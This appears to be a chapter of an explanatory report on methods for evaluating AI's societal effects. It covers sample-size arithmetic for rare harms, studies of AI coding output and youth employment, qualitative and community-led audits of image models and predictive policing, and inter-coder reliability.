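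A model that passes would still need a trial with people, who may not answer the questions. The trial would also need a new control group, because ordinary web searches now often return AI-written summaries, which Hong and colleagues had to block. People who look up their symptoms without opening a chatbot may therefore still be reading a language model's advice.

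## How can effects on society be evaluated?

The control group in a trial has to be unaffected by what is being tested. Researchers can arrange that for a few hundred volunteers, but a widely used AI system also affects people who never use it. If firms give junior tasks to a chatbot, a graduate who never uses it may be unable to find work, and so may a classmate who uses it every day. Comparing users with non-users would miss this effect because it harms both. Researchers have to study the labour market that both graduates are in, and they cannot observe how that market would have developed without the chatbot.

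### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms are too small to find in an ordinary trial but large across a population. Suppose that 1.0% of people make a serious financial mistake in a given year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 1.1%. The number of people a trial needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.011. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 163,000 people per group. With 1,000 per group, researchers would expect ten cases in one group and eleven in the other, which they could not tell from chance. But the same rise among 100 million users would mean 100,000 extra cases a year.

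Larger effects take far fewer people to detect. If the chatbot doubled the rate to 2.0%, about 2,300 people per group would be enough. A trial of a few thousand people can therefore give some reassurance about large effects but almost none about small ones.

A company with 100 million users could run the bigger trial on its own product, since 326,000 people are about 0.3% of its users. It would still have to find out who had made a financial mistake, which chat logs rarely record. If it compared two versions of the chatbot, it would measure how their effects differ, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

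Other harms arise because many organisations rely on the same system, which researchers call an algorithmic monoculture. If three employers use different screening programs that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and the programs' errors are unrelated, a good applicant to all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If they all use one such program, and it treats the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. Testing any single program would show the same 10% error rate in both cases.

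Institutions also change their rules in response to a technology. If a university can no longer tell who wrote an essay, it may return to handwritten exams, which affects even students who have never used a chatbot. Whether the change is harmful depends on how well the new exams work, and nobody can find that out by testing the chatbot.

### Pilots and staged releases

In a pilot, one hospital, business or public office adopts a system while researchers observe. In a staged release, a developer gives access to successively larger groups and can stop between stages. If the order in which offices get the system is random, those still waiting serve as a control group. Comparing the two groups can provide strong evidence of the system's effects in real working conditions, where staff may not have time to check its suggestions.

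The results may not apply elsewhere, though. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) mentions a randomised trial in which AI coding agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, and other studies that reported gains of 35–40%. A company that ran only one such study could have found either a loss or a gain.

A pilot can also find a benefit that disappears when everyone has the system. Job seekers who write applications with a chatbot may get more interviews while few others do so. Once everybody does, employers receive equally polished applications and nobody has an advantage. Weidinger and colleagues warn that small experiments can mislead because of such equilibrium effects, the adjustments people and firms make to one another after a change becomes widespread.

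Pilots expose real people to a system whose effects are uncertain. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that researchers therefore owe it to participants to design field trials that produce useful evidence. They write about machine learning projects for charities and public bodies, where researchers often treat deployment as the end goal. Without a comparison group or an outcome chosen in advance, a pilot mostly shows that the system can be installed and provides little evidence of its effects.

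### Impact assessments and natural experiments

Before deploying a system, an organisation can carry out an impact assessment by working through a set of questions about whom the system might affect and how. This takes few resources and records what the organisation expected, but it is not evidence that those expectations were right.

After deployment, assessors can track indicators such as employment or water use and interview people who are likely to notice changes. They can also find out who gained and who lost. In one study that Weidinger and colleagues cite, low-skilled employees experienced more negative emotions after AI was introduced, while high-skilled employees became more creative.

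Effects are difficult to assess after deployment because many other things change at the same time. Researchers can sometimes address this with a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the outcome determines who has access to a system. For example, if a government blocked a chatbot for a month, researchers could compare that country with a neighbour that did not. The comparison assumes that outcomes in the two countries would otherwise have changed in similar ways and that the block affected the outcome only by keeping people off the chatbot. If many people evaded the block, the comparison would understate the chatbot's effect. A month-long block would also reveal little about long-term effects, such as how five years of chatbot use changes a school system.

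### Incident records

The AI Incident Database and a similar collection kept by the OECD gather reports of harm that has already happened. One well-documented case, such as the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, can prove that a harm is possible and show how it came about.

Incident records cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how often people used the same systems without trouble. If reports double in a year when use triples, the harm per use may have fallen by a third, or journalists may have covered a smaller share of incidents. Some harms also involve no incident that could be reported, such as when a firm decides not to advertise a job because of AI.

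### Forecasts and simulations

Forecasters can estimate effects before a system is widely used. For employment, they typically compare what AI can do with the tasks that make up each job, which gives the job an exposure score. A high score does not show whether workers will benefit. An accountant whose tasks are mostly exposed might take on more clients or might be dismissed, and Weidinger and colleagues note that forecasters need further assumptions to predict which will happen. Comparisons with earlier technologies can help supply these assumptions, but only if the technologies are similar in relevant ways.

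Simulations are useful where experiments would be unethical or impossible. Weidinger and colleagues suggest modelling how a new biological hazard created with AI's help might be distributed. Such a model can show which assumptions make the outcome much worse, and therefore what would be most useful to find out, but it cannot show how likely anyone is to create the hazard.

### More code, but not much more software

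All these methods require choosing what to count, and the easiest thing to count may be far from the outcome that matters. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first suggests code as the developer types, the second writes and edits code with the developer, and the third works on a task alone. The table shows the average level of each kind of activity after developers had adopted all three, compared with before.

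| Measure | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. They also cite a result by another economist, Jones, that corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. At that value, fully automating tasks that account for half of spending would at most double output. An elasticity of 0.25 implies a lower ceiling.

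The effect is smaller still among consumers. Since the middle of 2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, modestly in the Google Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Their data also exclude software that companies write for internal use.

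The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a non-adopter in the same year might have been using AI unnoticed. To check that this method did not mistake ordinary growth for an effect of AI, they applied it to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. But the figures for commits and releases come from different groups of developers. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had already released something, and most had not. For example, among adopters of OpenAI's Codex agent, the commit analysis includes 41,139 people and the release analysis only 3,033. This difference between the groups could explain some of the gap between the 180% figure for commits and the 30% figure for releases.

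These are also averages of each developer's percentage change, which can be much higher than the change in total output. In an example adapted from the paper, one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. Their average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by 11%. This may help explain why *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, gives a much lower estimate. AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but the estimated increase in code contributions was 3.6%.

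The same problem affects attempts to measure harm. A count of AI-written scam emails measures activity, but the harm depends on how many get past spam filters and persuade somebody to pay. An evaluator who assumed that losses rise in line with emails could overestimate the losses as badly as someone who used lines of code to predict new software. Bottlenecks also may not last. If AI learned to review code reliably, releases could rise quickly even if it wrote code no faster.

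### Books, ideas and local water supplies

Something similar has happened in publishing. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined.

A lower average rating does not necessarily leave readers worse off. Suppose 100 books with an average rating of 7 are joined by 200 with an average of 4. The overall average falls to 5, but the first 100 books are still there. Readers are worse off if they can no longer find the better books, or if so few people find them that their authors stop writing. The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously, because a study of a marketplace for stock images found that a flood of new material crowded out existing suppliers.

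As Demirer and colleagues describe them, neither study measures whether the new work is more uniform. To find out, evaluators would have to compare the books with one another and with a similar sample from before 2022. They could not tell by grading one book at a time, because each of 200 nearly identical novels might seem original to someone who had not read the others.

Evaluators have to assess environmental effects in a particular place. A developer can measure how much energy a model uses to produce an answer, but the damage depends on how the local grid generates electricity and where the data centre gets its cooling water. The same data centre could seriously strain the water supply in a dry valley but not beside a large lake.

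### Young workers and disputed causes

Even when researchers measure the right outcome, they may disagree about its cause. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

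They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

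Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, accounting for some of these differences. The results below are for workers aged 22 to 25. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

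| Differences accounted for | Growth gap, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| Remote work, education and sensitivity to interest rates | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Accounting for education roughly halves the gap, and the last estimate is consistent with anything from a large fall to a small rise. It is unclear whether education belongs in the calculation, and the payroll data alone cannot settle the question. If graduates are struggling for some reason unrelated to AI, leaving education out exaggerates AI's role. But AI may be replacing the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

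Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue for a different explanation in *The Broken Ladder*. They say remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer experienced people. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analyse exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

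The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to mostly the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for both kinds of exposure and electricians near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, so the estimates depend heavily on the minority of occupations that rank high on one and low on the other.

Timing provides some support for remote work as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a commentary on the debate, points out that the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms and regions that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young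 job seekers* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of exposure to AI.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and still found a 15-point gap. They also found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. Remote work would not obviously produce that pattern, unless the tasks people hand over to AI are also the hardest to teach remotely. The classification of these two kinds of use is a weak point, because Claude made it.

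The studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson's team counted young people in work, whereas Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires, which falls if a firm takes on more senior staff without cutting junior jobs. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, and the gap in the payroll data has widened since then. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. On the present evidence, remote work probably explains a good part of the fall in junior hiring, and AI's contribution is uncertain.

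Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may already have been growing faster or planning cuts. Research in Denmark that linked surveys of AI use to employment records found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against a large early effect, though the research predates the current generation of AI agents.

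The answer affects what governments and employers should do. Lambert and Schindler think that better management of remote staff could solve much of the problem they describe, whereas replacement by AI would call for more drastic policies. Young people without jobs are badly off in either case, so a government could reasonably help them before economists agree on the cause.

### Collingridge's dilemma

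Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published evidence of the employment gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. By then, surveys suggested that nearly half of American workers were using generative AI. Anyone trying to protect entry-level jobs in 2022 would have had little more than exposure scores to rely on, which could not show whether AI would help young workers or replace them.

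David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. By the time a technology's effects are clear, firms have invested in it and workers have built their habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Weidinger and colleagues warn that society may by then be locked into a harmful technology.

Updating software can reverse only some of an AI system's effects on society. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but no company can bring back three years of missing junior jobs. People who did not get those jobs also missed the training they would have received, and firms may be short of experienced workers ten years later.

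Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and making decisions that are easy to reverse. A hospital using an AI system might keep staff who can do the task without it, and a school might try a new form of exam in one subject first. Such precautions cost money every year and may never prove necessary, so organisations tend to give them up.

### Monitoring and catastrophic risks

Monitoring after deployment suits harms that are gradual, visible and at least partly reversible, and it can cover enough people to reveal small effects. For example, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that reports employment each month by age and exposure to AI. A government that watched it could respond within months of a change, even if the cause was still disputed.

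Some people who worry about catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, reply that waiting for this kind of evidence is too dangerous, because the first clear data point might be the catastrophe itself. A few years without a catastrophe also provide little reassurance. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, four years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability of up to 53%, although hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high. The record becomes even less informative as models grow more capable, because past years involved weaker systems.

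This is a strong argument for testing dangerous capabilities before release and for acting on incomplete evidence when the possible loss is enormous, but it does not make the early evidence any better. For example, the laboratory trial with novices could not establish whether models with high biology scores helped them. A developer that held back every model with a high benchmark score might give up large benefits to prevent a harm that the models could not cause, while one that waited for a conclusive trial might release a model that could cause that harm.

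The disagreement is mostly about what to do while the evidence is weak, and the answer can differ from one harm to another. A university can monitor whether a chatbot is making students' essays more alike, and change its assignments if it is. But if a model might help someone start a pandemic, monitoring can only support precautions that are already in place, for example by detecting attempts at misuse before they succeed.

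Monitoring also requires preparation before release. Researchers could check whether the employment gap began before ChatGPT's release only because the payroll records went back to 2018. They found that exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, but their relative position had roughly returned to normal by November 2022. If a company or government wants to know whether a new system reduces trust in the news, it has to measure trust before people start using it, because nobody can collect that baseline afterwards.

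## What do qualitative methods add, and how far can they be trusted?

A benchmark can measure only the harms its designers thought of. People who favour qualitative methods argue that observing and questioning users reveals other harms, explains how harms come about, and gives those affected a say in what counts as harm. They also argue that numerical measures involve judgement. *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI* (2022) points out that evaluating a search engine requires someone to decide what makes a result good. It cites Raji and colleagues, who advise internal auditors to interview managers and engineers, partly to uncover the assumptions behind a company's metrics.

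Qualitative methods differ in how much the researcher controls. A researcher running a probing session chooses the system and the task, whereas an ethnographer joins a workplace and observes whatever happens there. More control makes findings easier to compare, but it also makes the researcher less likely to discover something unexpected.

### Probing without a fixed test

In open-ended probing, testers write their own inputs, keep the ones that produce bad outputs and explain what is wrong with those outputs. OpenAI's testers did this informally before the GPT-4o update. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, organised it on a much larger scale, with students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab testing text-to-image models.

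After workshops on AI safety, the students wrote prompts over about 12 weeks. Each prompt produced 12 images from several models, and the students submitted any image they thought harmful, along with the type of harm. At least 524 people took part, and they submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs.

The form listed familiar types of harm, such as stereotypes and sexual content, and had an "Other" box for comments. Many comments described failures that were not on the list. A participant in Ghana asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are an ethnic group, but the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. For a participant in Punjab, the model drew the goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of a veena, a traditional stringed instrument. A participant in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and expected a child touching the elders' feet, but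 the model drew a child shaking hands. Filters for violence or nudity are not designed to catch any of these failures.

Students also objected to images they had asked for, such as a Hindu man eating beef or a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple, and these comments are harder to act on. They are good evidence that some people find such images offensive, but they do not establish that a model should refuse to draw them, since a novelist may want one and some Hindus do eat beef. Rastogi and colleagues use the term "normative dissonance" only to describe the mismatch between standard safety categories and local moral boundaries, not to say whose boundary a model should respect.

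To find out what local recruitment adds, the researchers compared their data with an earlier online challenge that used the same interface and drew more than half its participants from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both. Of the earlier prompts, 74% mentioned something culturally specific, compared with 58% of the new ones. The local students covered a wider range of subjects, including food, ritual and law, while the earlier prompts focused more on art. Coaching probably explains some of that range, because the researchers reviewed the prompts every week and encouraged students to draw on their own surroundings.

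Use of the "Other" box also varied by location. Students in Ghana and Punjab commented on about 21% of their submissions, but those in Nigeria commented on only 0.3%, so the researchers excluded Nigeria from their analysis of new harms. Nigerian students probably encountered more harms outside the standard list than their comments suggest. Payment doesn't explain the difference, because students in Ghana and Nigeria were both paid per prompt. Perhaps the supervisors explained the form differently. A lack of open-ended comments is therefore weak evidence that a harm is absent.

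### Think-aloud sessions, interviews and focus groups

Think-aloud sessions can show how people interpret a system's answers, which probing does not always reveal. Participants say what they are thinking while they use the system, and the researcher records their speech and the screen. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they qualify for a benefit, reads the answer and says, "It sounds sure, so I won't ring the office." The chat log would show only that the conversation ended. In the medical trial, 30 transcripts revealed that people left out symptoms, and a think-aloud session might have revealed whether they forgot them or thought them irrelevant. However, talking can slow people down and make them more careful than they would be at home.

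Interviews can cover months of use. Interviewers usually begin with open questions, to avoid suggesting an answer, and then ask about particular occasions. The results depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In a focus group, participants also react to one another, which can remind them of things they would not have mentioned alone, though a confident speaker can sway the rest.

*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) used focus groups to study how image models depict South Asia. The researchers recruited 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Each participant attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed what makes a cultural representation good or bad. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers developed into a set of 120 and used to generate images with four models.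 In the second session, each participant judged the images for four or five prompts before the group discussed them.

Participants described three kinds of failure. Sometimes the models did not recognise a subject. They could imitate Monet but not well-known painters from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. Sometimes they fell back on a dominant culture, often Indian rather than Western. One Bangladeshi participant thought the men in turbans in images of Bangladesh's war of independence looked like Indian soldiers. The models also repeated stereotypes. A request for people spending their day in Peshawar produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws and none of the city's old buildings or markets.

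The Peshawar image might pass an accuracy test, since the city presumably has dusty streets. The participants complained that foreign media had portrayed their country this way all their lives, and that the models were now adding to that portrayal. A rater who did not know that history would have little reason to object.

The study cannot show how often the models make these mistakes. Participants saw four images per prompt, and Qadri and colleagues say that the study is not a systematic evaluation. Participants had to speak English, and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, so the groups probably under-represented poorer and rural people. These limits barely affect the evidence that the failures exist, but they greatly weaken any claim about what South Asians in general think of them.

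### "Thick" evaluation

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) later developed this into a general argument, using a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records only that someone closed one eye, while a thick description includes what the wink meant, for instance that two people were sharing a joke. Qadri and colleagues argue that most tests of cultural representation are thin because they check whether an image contains the right objects, or count skin tones, and miss what the image means to the people in it.

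The researchers held four-hour workshops with 37 people: 15 from India and 11 each from Sri Lanka and Pakistan. Participants had already written prompts about their own cultures and individually commented on the results, so everyone had a view before hearing the others. Their comments fell into five groups.

| Dimension | What participants looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a real object looks right | Models could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly |
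| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, never included a beach |
| Specificity | Whether details belong to this group or to a neighbouring one | The saris looked northern Indian, and a Marathi sari is a little different |
| Coherence | Whether the parts of a scene belong together | Women at a Pakistani press club, where they go to protest, wore jewellery as if for a picnic |
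| Connotation | What the image suggests about people | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

One Sri Lankan participant gave an image two out of five. A developer who saw only the score would not know that the mother looked European or that a boy seemed to be wearing a sari. A general instruction to show more diversity would not have helped everyone either. A participant from Kashmir explained that adding women in hijabs might make images more diverse elsewhere, but Muslims are the majority in Kashmir, so diversity there would mean showing Muslims without hijabs and women of other religions.

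Qadri and colleagues conclude that cultural representation has no single correct answer to measure against. They still consider thin tests useful, especially for detecting incorrectness, and want thick evaluation to complement them.

The boundary between thick and thin is less firm than the names suggest, because people can often count something once participants have identified it. For example, a developer could generate 500 images of Sri Lanka and count how many show beaches. In Pakistan, one participant defended images of women in traditional dress as true to the culture, and another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern setting. One in four is already a numerical target, and a varied set of images could satisfy both participants.

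But counting works only while the categories remain right. A participant from India said that her mother and grandmother used to cover their heads but that she no longer saw women in villages doing so, so a test based on their habits would now give an outdated image a high score. Some judgements may never fit a scoring rule, because participants could only say that an image had the wrong "vibe". Researchers would have to go back to the community regularly, and that need is a stronger argument for thick evaluation than the claim that nobody can quantify culture.

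### Ethnography inside a police force

Ethnographers study people in their ordinary surroundings, whereas workshop participants judge images that researchers show them. Ethnographers also compare what people do with what they say and what their records show. *Key points for an ethnography of AI* (2024), a commentary by anthropologists, welcomes the growing interest in the method but warns that researchers can distort their findings if they do not engage properly with the place they study.

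Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan studied how the Delhi Police map crime. In Analytics India Magazine's interview *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*, Marda says she and Narayan had hoped to examine datasets, models and outcomes, but realised after spending time with the police that they had to begin earlier, with how people created the data.

In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan describes maps that used calls to the emergency number and formal complaints made at police stations. Call takers sorted each call into a type of crime. Some told her that people in poor areas were always fighting, or that women who reported sexual harassment mostly wanted to teach men a lesson. The location database worked badly for people in temporary settlements without standard addresses. None of this was visible on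 the map, where each call appeared as a dot.

Officers also interpreted the maps to suit what they already believed. One officer blamed "Muslim areas" for the city's crime and showed Narayan the previous days' maps. When she pointed out that these areas looked free of crime, he replied that the residents went elsewhere to steal. By her account, officers treated low figures for such areas as an exception and even a small rise as confirmation. A test of the software's accuracy would not reveal this, because the fault is in how people use its output.

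The fieldwork shows how prejudice can enter crime data but not how much it changes the totals. Marda says that the police take calls from poorer people less seriously, which would remove crimes in poor areas from the map. Narayan argues that poor people are over-represented in the statistics. Both could be right about different crimes or different stages of recording, but researchers cannot tell from observation alone which effect is larger. They could test this by giving call takers the same recorded calls with different addresses.

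Delhi Police staff also did much of the mapping by hand. Marda describes this mapping as the foundation for CMAPS, a predictive system that the police and a partner institute began developing in 2015, according to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*. Her study is therefore strong evidence about the data such a system would inherit, but weaker evidence about what the system later did. Marda thinks the police should abandon predictive policing altogether. Her fieldwork is a good reason to distrust predictions based on Delhi's records, but extending that conclusion to every police force depends on research from other places, which she also cites.

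### Audits led by the people affected

Narayan and Marda chose what to study in Delhi, but in a community-led audit, members of an affected group choose the questions, collect the evidence and decide which problems matter most. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes work from 2022 in which people without technical training led large investigations of this kind, with help in forming hypotheses and in gathering and presenting evidence. *MonitrLLM* itself collects people's chatbot conversations and adds information that ordinary logs lack: what each person was trying to do and how they thought it went.

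*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) sets out a procedure for evaluating speech-to-text systems. Community members write or approve test phrases that reflect how they really talk, including mixed languages and honorifics. They judge whether the system got the words and the meaning right and whether they would trust it, then rank the failures by seriousness. The ranking matters because a standard error rate usually counts every wrong word equally, even though dropping an honorific might insult someone in a way that dropping "the" would not.

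The evidence that ordinary people can do this work is encouraging but early. *Queering the Audits* (2026) gave queer people without auditing experience a list of harm types and guiding questions, and they identified concrete harms from their own lives. The exercise was small, and it used hypothetical scenarios, so it tested the method rather than any product.

"Participation" can also involve very different amounts of control. Rastogi and colleagues designed the task and the form but encouraged students to define harm for themselves. Qadri and colleagues call their focus groups community-centred rather than participatory, because the researchers chose which images people saw. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) had educators in Hawai'i help design the audit tools, and it argues that communities should eventually be able to build their own.

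Even a well-organised group may not get access to the system. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. The audit count comes from Eticas, which carries out such audits and so has an interest in demand for them, but anyone can check it by looking for audits it missed. Most of the published work is by outside experts, and they are sometimes turned away too. Amnesty International tried to audit a government system in the Indian state of Telangana and could not get access.

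Researchers can interview people affected by a system without its owner's permission, but those people cannot always see the harm. Eticas audited Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals that a patient may be deteriorating, using 2,874 patient records and interviews with staff. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its warnings about men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those about women, a difference no patient could have noticed from her own care.

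### Would another researcher agree?

A common objection to qualitative work is that the findings depend on who interprets the material. For some tasks, researchers can measure how much by having two people separately apply the same codebook, a written set of categories with definitions and examples, and comparing the results.

Suppose that two coders each read 100 chatbot transcripts and mark those that contain harmful advice.

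| | Coder B: harmful | Coder B: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: harmful | 20 | 8 |
| Coder A: not harmful | 7 | 65 |

They agree on 85 transcripts, or 85%. But they would agree on many even if they labelled transcripts at random, because both say "not harmful" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Coder A marks 28% of transcripts as harmful and coder B marks 27%, so by chance both would say "harmful" in 0.28 × 0.27 = 7.6% of cases and "not harmful" in 0.72 × 0.73 = 52.6%. Adding these gives pₑ ≈ 0.60, so κ ≈ (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62. With only 100 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.80.

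Whether 0.62 is good enough depends on the use. The two coders agreed on only 20 of the 35 transcripts that at least one of them marked as harmful, so their labels would be a poor basis for suspending particular users' accounts. But their totals, 28 and 27, are almost the same, so a rough estimate of how common harmful advice is might still be sound. That would require their errors to balance out, which similar totals do not prove.

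Kappa also depends on how rare the harm is. If the coders agreed on two harmful and 83 harmless transcripts and disagreed on the other 15 in the same way, they would still agree on 85%, but kappa would fall to about 0.13. Percentage agreement alone can therefore make unreliable coding of a rare harm look reliable.

The coders should next read the 15 disputed transcripts together. They may find that the codebook's rule on harmful advice doesn't cover omitted warnings. They should correct the rule and test it on new transcripts, because agreement on the old ones would partly reflect their discussion. If they still disagree for good reasons, they can report both readings.

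Two coders in London might agree perfectly that a picture of bearded Pakistani men is unproblematic, yet both miss the stereotype. Qadri and colleagues instead developed the themes in their thematic analysis through repeated discussion among the researchers. A kappa for labelling individual passages would be little help in judging whether the resulting themes were insightful. Readers of such work need to see how the researchers got from the transcripts to the themes, and how they interpreted participants whose accounts did not fit those themes.

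Benchmark researchers also rely on coding. The reviewers of the 445 benchmark papers agreed less closely than these hypothetical coders, so subjectivity is a problem in benchmark research as well as in interview studies.

### How many people or transcripts are enough?

A small sample can be good at finding a pattern and poor at measuring it. If a pattern occurs in 5% of conversations, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains at least one example is

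1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If a pattern appears in 5% of transcripts, a researcher who reads 30 chosen at random has a 79% chance of finding it at least once. This assumes they recognise the pattern every time they see it. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, the chance falls to about 66%.

Suppose one of the 30 transcripts contains the pattern. The obvious estimate of its frequency is 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. Finding no examples would not rule out a frequency of 10%. Estimating a frequency of 5% to within two percentage points would take around 460 transcripts.

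Rarer patterns also take more reading just to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a researcher must read 59 transcripts if the pattern occurs in 5% of conversations and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

Qualitative researchers often use purposive sampling instead, choosing people for what they are likely to know. Suppose a problem affects 5% of all users but 40% of those who use a screen reader. A researcher who interviewed eight randomly chosen screen-reader users would have a 98% chance of finding someone who has had the problem. The researcher could not conclude that 40% of all users have it, but would need only eight interviews to find it instead of 59.

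A sampling plan should explain these choices before the interviews begin. Qadri and colleagues, for example, reported that they received 219 responses for their focus groups, excluded people who had only visited the country as tourists or who worked for a major technology company, invited 52 people and ended up with 36 participants. This lets readers see who was missing.

Researchers often stop recruiting participants when new interviews no longer produce new themes, a point they call saturation. This is a sensible rule for deciding when they have interviewed enough similar people, but it cannot show what people left out of the study would have said. For example, interviews conducted only in English may reach saturation without including anyone who mostly uses a chatbot in Bengali.

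### Selective quotation, cost and burden

A researcher with hundreds of pages of transcript can find a quotation to support almost any conclusion. One safeguard is to label each quotation with an anonymous participant number, as Qadri and colleagues do. In their published account of focus groups, every quotation about the portrayal of Dalits, a group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, comes from one Dalit academic. She pointed out, among other things, that images of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed upper-caste customs. The participant numbers let readers see that these quotations give one well-informed person's view rather than that of Dalits in general.

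Researchers can also search for counter-examples. If most participants dislike images of traditional dress, the analyst looks for participants who defend the images and either explains the difference or changes the conclusion. The workshop account does this by reporting the dispute over women's clothing in Pakistan. Researchers can also use triangulation, which means comparing different kinds of evidence about the same question. Narayan, for example, could compare what the officer said about "Muslim areas" with his maps. Triangulation helps less when the sources share a fault, such as when police maps and police interviews both leave out crimes that nobody reported.

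Qualitative work is expensive per participant, but its total cost is often modest. The 36 participants in the 2023 focus groups each received the local equivalent of $300, or about $10,800 in total. Researchers' time is probably the largest expense, since they have to transcribe, sometimes translate, and read everything more than once. A company could fund a study like this for each major product, but not for each weekly update. Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is hard to scale.

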